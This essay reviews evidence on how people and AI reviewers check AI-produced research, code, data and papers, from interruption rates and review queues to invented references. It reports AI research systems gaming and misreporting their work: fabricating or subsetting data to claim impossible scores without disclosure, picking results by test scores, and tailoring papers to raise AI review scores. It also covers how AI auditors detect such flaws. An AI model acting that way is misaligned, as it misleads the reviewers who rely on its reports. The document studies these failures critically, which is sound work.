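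Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, so the earlier finding may not be a sign of growing complacency. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next. Anthropic attributes the increase to people moving from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

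Switching to automatic approval is sensible if reviewers are still watching the agent. Someone who has to approve 200 harmless commands in an afternoon will probably stop reading them, as doctors do with repeated alerts. A reviewer who isn't clicking "yes" every minute can think about whether the agent is solving the right problem. Automatic approval is also less misleading than approving each command unread, because nobody can later mistake it for evidence that a person checked.

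The interruption figures don't measure how well people watch. An interruption is good evidence that the user was paying attention at that moment, but users also interrupt to add a detail they forgot to mention. The other 91% of turns include some that the user watched closely and was satisfied with, and some that ran while the user was away. To tell whether experienced users catch more mistakes, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions the agent took and how many of them users stopped.

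The comparison also doesn't separate changes in users over time from differences between users. Those who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing from the start to let it work without intervening. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

Approving individual actions is a small part of approving research. Schwartz could have let Claude run every command without asking for permission and still caught the wrong formula, because he caught it by re-deriving the result. Automatic approval is more dangerous when an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the data, or when the person also skips the final review because the run seemed to go smoothly.

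### When work waits instead

Reviewers who can't keep up can let work wait instead of approving it unread. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found signs of this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. Developers using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can install).

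The effect shrank at almost every stage. Lines of code rose 17-fold, commits 2.8-fold, pull requests 2.5-fold, the number of projects developers worked on 1.5-fold, and releases 1.3-fold. If reviewers had approved everything, one might expect the rise in releases to be much closer to the 2.5-fold rise in pull requests.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

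(½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of work arriving from AI and H is the human effort spent on it, both measured relative to their starting levels. If A rises to 2.5 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 23%. Even an unlimited supply of AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. If human effort also doubles, output more than doubles.

Under the model's assumptions, work can't be released without the human effort. Rubber-stamp approval removes that limit, since signing something unread takes almost no effort. The small rise in releases is therefore evidence that many of these developers, or the people who reviewed their code, didn't approve code without reading it.

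This evidence is indirect, though, because Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from the shrinking effects, and other explanations would also fit. Developers may put more into each release instead of releasing more often, and many may use AI for experiments they never meant to publish. Much of the shrinkage, from 17 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits, also happens before anyone else would normally review the code.

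*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measures code review directly. The August 2026 version uses records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding agents earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of tasks that firms completed didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This is the opposite of rubber-stamping, though worse code may account for some of the extra revisions. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026, and finds that the paper still supports the view that people can't review code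 as fast as AI produces it.

A review queue also formed at the company that He and colleagues studied, before the company found ways around it. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take more than about 63 hours from the first commit. This figure peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the delay peaked at 66 hours and then fell because a growing share skipped the slow queue. Late in the study, the company began to let AI review and approve some changes automatically.

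Chen and Stratton's firms had to review about a quarter more pull requests, which their reviewers could manage by taking longer. This company had three times as many, and its target counted the pull requests engineers merged, whether or not anyone had read them. One company's experience can't show that either condition is enough to make reviewers with a backlog start rubber-stamping. But the order of events suggests that a laboratory will see review times lengthen before reviewers stop checking properly, and that shorter review times aren't a sign of improvement unless someone knows what caused them.

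## Experiments on checking AI-produced research, data and code

Few experiments have tested how well people or AIs check AI-produced research. The human checkers ranged from crowdworkers to specialists reading proposals in their own field, and some studies used an AI checker.

### What reviewers miss without AI

Experts overlook many errors in human-written papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a medical journal asked 607 of its reviewers to assess three reports of clinical trials. Researchers had added nine major errors, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* identifies the journal as the *BMJ* and gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0 for the different papers. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, no reviewer in several studies of this kind found every error,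 and some found none.

Experienced reviewers reported only about a third of the major errors in human-written papers, and haste doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a *BMJ* trial of reviewer training that *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes, reviewers without the training spent an average of 108 minutes on a manuscript. The share they reported may understate what they noticed, since someone who has found three serious faults can already recommend rejection and may not list the rest. The doctors who approved AI-drafted replies to patients caught about the same share. Since reviewers report so few of the major errors in human-written papers, a similar figure for AI-written papers would not by itself be evidence of automation bias.

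Reviewers also notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The overlap was 3% between human reviewers and 21% between AI reviewers, so a second human reviewer should add more new points than a second AI reviewer would. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, the best AI reviewer scored 60% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. However, the AI reviewers could leave out their weaker points because they were limited to five, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average.

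Reviewers' final decisions vary too. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had picked a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected 75% of them. Expert approval is informative, but a single approval is weak evidence even when the reviewers do their job.

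### Checking numbers that an AI extracted

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 American crowdworkers on a routine research task. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, along with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table. They could accept the value or mark it as wrong. The researchers had made up the wrong values to imitate mistakes language models had made on such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

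Participants handled about two-thirds of the seven correctly. Accepting everything would have scored 43% and rejecting everything 57%, so they were checking, but not very well. Everyone saw a suggested value, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made without one.

Participants' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of values with garbled digits and 77% of those the AI had supposedly copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of values that broke the rules about which emissions count, although these rules were on every screen. One value was correct, but participants had to know that there are two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% of them accepted it.

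Deference can't explain this last result, because most people wrongly overruled the AI. Many participants seem not to have understood the harder tables well enough to judge them. A reviewer who compares the numbers in an AI-written paper with its data files could have the same problem, catching copying mistakes but missing an unsuitable measure.

Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more wrong values, which Beck and colleagues attribute to saving effort. But they also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the rest. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

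Saving effort could explain both changes. Having to supply a replacement may also have made people test their objections and withdraw those they couldn't support. Either way, the requirement made people less likely to object. That may be acceptable when false objections and missed errors count equally, as they did in this scoring. The requirement is a worse rule for research in which one wrong number can undermine a paper and a false alarm takes ten minutes to check.

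A cash bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75 by finishing in the most accurate 10%. For a typical participant, that chance was worth about 7.5 pence, so this was a weak test of whether people check more when they are paid for accuracy. A bonus also can't help someone who doesn't understand the table.

The AI's early record had no effect either. Half of the participants saw three correct values first and the other half saw three wrong ones, yet both groups treated the next seven in the same way. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, a failure changed people's trust and checking. Perhaps the crowdworkers missed some of the early errors, or judged each table separately.

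Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. A tendency to reject values improves accuracy when four in seven are wrong. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same people might still catch more errors but be less accurate overall, because they would have far more correct values to reject. The experiment therefore shows that sceptics catch more errors, but not that they are better at telling correct values from wrong ones.

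Response times did not help identify careless work. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. A log of response times can reveal a one-second approval, but it is of little use for telling who checked well when everyone spends about a minute.

### Trust in an unchecked literature review

A systematic literature review surveys the research on a question using a documented search and explicit rules for including studies. Islam, Sami and colleagues (*Usable Is Not Enough*, 2026) built CoSLR, an AI system that drafts these reviews. A person must approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include, and approve the final report. The 63 people who tried it came mostly from software engineering, and 40 described themselves as researchers.

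After about 15 minutes with the system, participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". The average was 3.02 out of 5, with 35% giving a 4 or 5 and 30% giving a 1 or 2. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust the output more, though the correlation was modest (0.30). Researchers gave high ratings somewhat less often than other participants (30% against 43.5%), but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

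Islam and colleagues rightly warn that these ratings don't show that anyone would skip a check. Participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the three approvals the system already required. Nobody measured the quality of the reports, so a rating of 4 might have been reasonable. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that general attitudes to AI affect how people check, but the students in Skitka's study followed instructions from an aid they distrusted.

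The study is more useful for showing that a user can complete each approval with a single confirmation, without opening a source. If a user did this every time, CoSLR's records would show three human approvals for a review that nobody had checked. Seventy percent of participants said they would prefer more opportunities to intervene by hand.

### Reviewing code with a machine's comments

An AI that helps with checking can also change what people look at. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 professional developers. They reviewed some code from scratch, some starting from a review by ChatGPT, and some starting from a review that covered every major problem. The researchers had written this last review, and ChatGPT had reworded it.

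On average, the developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had raised. They concentrated on the places it had pointed to and may have overlooked others. Starting from ChatGPT's review led them to report more trivial problems than reviewing from scratch did. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), it did not help them find more of the serious problems, save time or feel more confident.

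Reviewers may have kept 89% of the comments because most were valid, so the shift in their attention is better evidence of deference. It resembles the mammogram result, where readers did worst on the cancers that the computer had left unmarked. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 at the time, and current models would probably find more of the serious bugs. If a better AI reviewer still directs people's attention, the team will catch more bugs overall, but the human reviewer will be a weaker check on whatever the AI misses.

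### Judging ideas before anyone has tested them

Approving a research proposal is harder to study, because nobody knows at the time whether the idea is good. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford found that experts in natural language processing rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas by human researchers. To see how such ideas turn out, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. An AI had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

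| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell much more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain this, because the human ideas kept their scores on three of the four measures. People who worked on AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 against 113), but reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored lower on average than the human ideas, though with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

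Reviewers in both rounds didn't know which ideas came from AI, so they weren't deferring to a machine. The text of the AI proposals made the ideas look better than they were. Someone who approves proposals can make this mistake without any particular trust in AI, and a warning about automation bias wouldn't help them.

Reviewers also had trouble telling which ideas were good. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after the experiments was weak in most cases, and for the AI ideas' excitement scores it was moderately negative. Part of this could be noise, given how much reviewers differ, but the result suggests that approval based on a proposal alone poorly predicts what the research will find.

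These ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from newer AI agents with research papers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals lower. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. So these experts weren't misled in the same way, but finished papers are a tougher comparison than other researchers' untested ideas.

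Reviewers' findings also depend on what they look for. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents contained copied ideas and to search for the sources. The experts judged that 18 of 50 documents (36%) had taken all or much of their method from earlier papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed this judgment for 12 of the 18 (24% of all documents). Most of the other six remained unconfirmed because Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors.

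Fourteen of the 50 were showcase examples that other researchers had already published. Four came from Si and colleagues' 2024 study and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers. Five of the 14 were among the confirmed cases. The software that generated the proposals checked each one for copying by comparing it with similar papers, but it discarded only about 1% of them.

Gupta and Pruthi didn't give the experts any human-written proposals, so it isn't clear how much copying an equally determined search would find in those. Authors may also be quick to agree that someone has copied them. Still, the results show that a favourable novelty rating can be weak evidence that a proposal is original. A reviewer who scores a proposal for novelty relies mostly on papers they remember, while the experts in this study searched for a paper that would prove the proposal unoriginal.

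### How much judgment there is to preserve

If expert reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones, little is lost when they approve them unread. The most direct evidence on whether they can comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the others. Baig and colleagues then compared the preferences of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with each other.

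Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussion, where it reached 68%. These preferences made up 65 of the 353 comparisons made after the discussion. The final test contains 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, out of five. Other researchers matched the confident researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5, the best AI model tested in August 2026, matched it 60% of the time.

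Agreement isn't the same as being right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% then means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% means about 62%. A model that agrees 60% of the time with researchers who are right 87% of the time would be right on about 64% of the clear-cut pairs. These figures are rough. If the researchers share mistaken beliefs, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and 53% agreement is too close to chance to show that they had any skill.

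Expert judgment is valuable for the clear-cut pairs, and a laboratory that let the model choose would lose much of that value. For the other pairs, a quick individual reading adds little. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal, which may be more than a busy reviewer would take. A laboratory could plausibly lose little by approving most proposals unread if someone could pick out the ones worth arguing about, but the researchers in this study identified those only after discussing all of the proposals.

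The disagreements also had different causes. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal. More careful reading could have prevented the misreadings, but only an experiment could settle whether a technique works.

AI may already make some research decisions better than the people who would approve them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight machine learning problems. Each participant decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI wrote the code and ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn scored the results of the experiments rather than how promising the plans looked. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt at each problem with less than half the computing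 time (an estimated human-to-model ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37).

If that holds more widely, a scientist who insists on approving each experiment, and often changes the plan, could make the research worse through automation neglect. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, whereas the TASTE proposals concern questions that may have neither. Human judgment is probably more useful for choosing which question to ask and for checking that the reported results came from the experiment described.

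### What the final paper conceals

Even a careful reviewer can miss a flaw that leaves no sign in the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that run whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't have encountered it before. In one experiment, they secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples at random. A legitimate method should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively.

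Three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported a score of 100%, and another reported 97%. In these runs and one other, the system had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. A reader who knew about the mislabelled examples would have seen at once that a perfect score was impossible, but real reviewers rarely know the highest score a method could legitimately reach.

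The systems also chose which results to report based partly on test scores, which researchers are supposed to keep for a final check. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores within sets of five candidate results, so that the candidate with the worst results in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then picked that candidate 49% of the time, but never when the scores were in their original order. Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

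Reporting only the best of many methods exaggerates results even if every number in the paper is accurate. Suppose a system tries 20 equally good methods, and luck moves each test score up or down by about one percentage point (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will look almost two points better than it really is. If the paper describes only that method, readers can't correct for the other 19.

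Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They gave the auditor either the paper alone or the paper with the project's code and logs.

| Flaw | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with logs and code too |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
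| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor model did about as well as chance. No person did any checking, so the experiment measures how much a paper reveals and is not evidence about whether people defer to AI. A human specialist might do better than this model with only the paper, or worse with thousands of lines of logs.

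The comparison also somewhat favours the logs. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. For leaked test data, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper. If so, nobody could have found the flaw by reading the paper, and the 45.5% for that flaw follows from how they built the test. Real leaks are often just as invisible, though, because an author who doesn't know about a bug can't report it.

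Even with logs and code, the auditor would be hard to use on its own. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, and a person would have to sort through all 348. That is still far less work than auditing 1,000 projects by hand, though 22 flawed projects would get through. Access is also an obstacle, because most of the research systems Ding and colleagues surveyed didn't release their seeds or execution traces.

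Newer systems may cheat less. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor read the full transcripts and logs of their runs, and it flagged none of the final submissions from four leading 2026 models. They confirmed by hand that the submissions it did flag had broken the rules, but any cheating the auditor missed would count as honest work.

Better AI reviewers can find many errors from the paper alone when the text contains evidence of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The best and combined results look much better than the one in three errors caught by the *BMJ* reviewers, but the papers and errors were different, and Litvak used an AI to decide which comments matched a planted error.

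The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch those 71 errors. Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were wrong, so an editor would have to work through about 50 comments per paper without knowing how many to take seriously. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged its absence.

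## AI-written papers and proofs in real review

Nobody plants errors in ordinary peer review, so it seldom reveals how many flaws reviewers miss. It does show how reviewers handle AI-written work when they have other papers to read and a deadline to meet.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three papers by The AI Scientist, their automated research system, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, with a lower bar for acceptance. This one invited papers on the limits of deep learning, including reports of ideas that hadn't worked. The conference's leaders, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board agreed to the experiment.

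The team gave the system only the workshop's broad theme. The system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote the papers. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and that the formatting was right, but they did not change the papers.

The workshop's reviewers assessed 43 papers, knowing that an AI had written some of them but not which. One of the three AI papers scored 6, 7 and 6 (two "weak accepts" and an "accept"), which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The team withdrew it, having decided beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the outcome because researchers hadn't yet agreed on rules for publishing fully automated work. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

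The team also reviewed the papers and judged one good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. They say the system's common faults include underdeveloped ideas, code that implements the main idea wrongly, weak methods and inaccurate citations.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three average submissions each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and no more than one 22% of the time. One success in three is therefore consistent with papers as good as the average submission or worse. The success rate for everything the system wrote must be lower than one in three, unless the papers that people discarded were just as good.

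During selection, someone had also done part of the reviewers' work by confirming that the code ran and matched the idea. A referee with only the paper can't easily check this. The check is especially important for a negative result, which the successful paper reported, because a bad idea and a bug in the code can look the same in a results table.

This experiment, like the blinded reviews of research ideas, does not test automation bias. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, which may have made them stricter with all of them. The scores show that an AI-written paper, after human selection, can satisfy competent reviewers, but not that its findings are correct.

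Yamada and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer, which they describe as comparable to human reviewers. They compared its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's own, and used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees as the human benchmark. Both the Automated Reviewer and the human committee matched the decisions they were compared with 66% of the time, with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally. But the human committee would have accepted only 17% of the papers that the other committee rejected. The Automated Reviewer would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025, so a laboratory that used it to keep out weak papers would let through about half of them.

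A paper can also score well with an AI reviewer and still have serious faults. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built that starts from a published paper's code and tries to improve on the paper. An AI reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems. The developers' own inspection and the reviews from Agents4Science, a conference for AI-driven research, still found important limitations. Miyai and colleagues warn that such systems can tailor their writing to raise review scores, and that fabricated descriptions are hard to detect, even for developers with access to the code.

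### More papers than reviewers can read

Three extra papers added little to the workshop's workload, but one system can now write far more. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a system called FARS that started on 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or one every two and a half hours. At 108 minutes per paper, the average for the *BMJ* reviewers, one person would need about 300 hours to read them all. Someone working eight hours each weekday would work about 100 hours in the time FARS took to write them.

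Pal and Mueller propose software that maps such a collection and its scores from an AI reviewer, to help people decide which papers to read closely. That is a sensible use of scarce time, but the scores alone don't narrow the choice much, because about three quarters of the 103 papers they analysed scored between 5 and 6. They acknowledge that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review.

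Submissions have also grown at arXiv, where volunteer moderators screen papers before they appear. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is annual growth of about 10% over the first eight years and 40% over the last two. In Naito's capacity model, moderators who start with 50% more time than they need would run out of spare time after more than four years at the first rate and just over one year at the second. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

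On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI heavily. arXiv received about 42,000 papers that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, so one month can't show that the cap failed. But the total can still rise if more people submit, and most researchers already write fewer than two papers a month.

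In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, the scientist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. The objection has some force for a careful group that can finish three good projects in a month. Without a cap, however, moderators would have half as much time for each paper if submissions doubled and their hours stayed the same.

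These numbers are evidence of a growing workload, but only indirect evidence of rubber-stamping, because moderators screen papers for basic standards and don't certify the results. AI doesn't explain all of the growth, which began long before language models could write a paper.

A 2025 study of more than two million preprints, published in *Science* by Kusumegi and colleagues, gives a better estimate of AI's contribution. Naito cites its finding that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Kusumegi and colleagues inferred who had adopted them from the wording of abstracts. Random errors in that classification would make the gain look smaller by mixing users with non-users. Errors that fall mostly on non-native English writers, a known fault of early detectors, could distort the comparison between backgrounds.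 Researchers who already planned to write more may also have adopted the tools sooner, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

### Invented references

An invented reference is strong evidence that somebody skipped a check, because looking it up would have exposed it. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, had at least two references that it calls "likely" hallucinations. Naito repeats this figure. The study's software looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. It flags a reference only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong, and ignores slips such as a wrong year. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of references.

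Other counts at similar conferences are lower. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references from 51 of the 4,841 papers they scanned, though the list's heading gives 53. They mention finding hundreds, so 100 is a minimum. GPTZero, which published the list, sells detection software, and Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR has hired it to screen submissions, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem. But the list is public, and anyone can look up the entries. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses the same 100 references, so it doesn't independently confirm how common they are.

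In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scanned 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen people checked these by hand over about a month and found that 51% were valid, 19% pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 29% were invalid.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly such software can mislead. İlter first reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on AI could not be traced. After a reader's question, he repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and found that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. The first program had garbled valid identifiers. None of the references it flagged was fabricated, and it failed to read any references from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated ones.

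| Audit | Papers | What counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two likely inventions | About 5% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | At least one on the published list | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences, 2025 | At least one invalid reference, checked by hand | 1.6% |
| İlter | 50 surveys, 2025–26 | At least two fabrications, checked by hand | 4% |

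These figures conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues flagged references by their titles, so they could miss a real title with invented authors, which Russinovich and colleagues count. İlter's rate per reference is tiny, but 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two of the 50 papers, or 4%. That sample is too small to confirm the figure of one in twenty, but it shows how a very low rate per reference can occur alongside fabrications in a noticeable share of papers.

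Even a small error rate in the software makes a large difference, however. Suppose a paper has 40 references, all real, and the software wrongly flags 1% of them at random. About 6% of such papers would have at least two flags, which is more than Russinovich and colleagues found. If the software wrongly flags only 0.1%, fewer than one paper in a thousand would. The one-in-twenty figure is therefore sound only if their web search removed nearly all the false flags.

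Software also misses fabricated references. Nine of İlter's 13 mixed parts of real publications with invented details, and two of those nine had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. An automatic comparison of authors caught only two of the nine.

Some invalid references have causes other than AI. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 0.85% of papers from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a website's "cite" button supplied it. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and was 1.6% in 2025, so AI can account for at most about 0.7 percentage points of the 2025 rate, unless AI errors had already replaced some of the older human ones.

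The evidence that fabricated references are increasing is stronger than the evidence of how common they are. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-processing conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed fabricated references at one conference rose from three in its 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. That audit confirmed only 30 of the 464 suspicious references it identified across the field.

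Some entries on GPTZero's list would have looked wrong to anyone who read them. Two listed the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and one of these had an identifier marked "to be updated". A person could have typed that as a placeholder, but the authors and at least three reviewers didn't get it fixed before publication.

Reviewers have a reasonable excuse for most of the others. Looking up 40 references at a minute each takes 40 minutes, which a reviewer could spend on the method instead. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake. The sample is small, but the answers fit the results. Russinovich and colleagues' software checks references for about four cents a paper, so it makes little sense to give reviewers this job. The authors signed the paper, so an invented reference reflects more on them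 than on how well reviewers examined the science.

Even with software, arXiv's one-year ban for unchecked AI content will be hard to enforce. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. If every paper submitted in September had 40 real references, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references would have flagged more than 13,000 papers. Moderators would have to check these by hand before they could fairly ban anyone.

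### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers may be using AI as well. Naito cites a 2025 *Nature* article by Miryam Naddaf for the estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. The estimate came from Pangram Labs, another company that sells detection software.

If the software wrongly flags a share f of human reviews and correctly flags a share t of AI reviews, then

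true share = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)

If 21% of reviews are flagged, a false-alarm rate (f) of 1% and a detection rate (t) of 90% imply that the true share is about 22%. If f is 10% and t is 100%, the true share is 12%. The 21% estimate is therefore reliable if false alarms are rare, but much too high if they are common. Naito notes that widely used detectors in a 2023 study misclassified more than half of essays by non-native English writers, and that simple prompting helped AI text escape detection. Newer tools may do much better, but ICLR's reviewers come from all over the world, so errors on non-native writing would matter here.

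A detector also can't show whether the reviewer assessed the paper, because it only classifies the review's wording. One reviewer might study a paper for three hours, make rough notes and ask an AI to turn them into a review. Another might paste the paper into an AI and submit whatever comes back. Only the second is rubber-stamping, but the 21% may include both.

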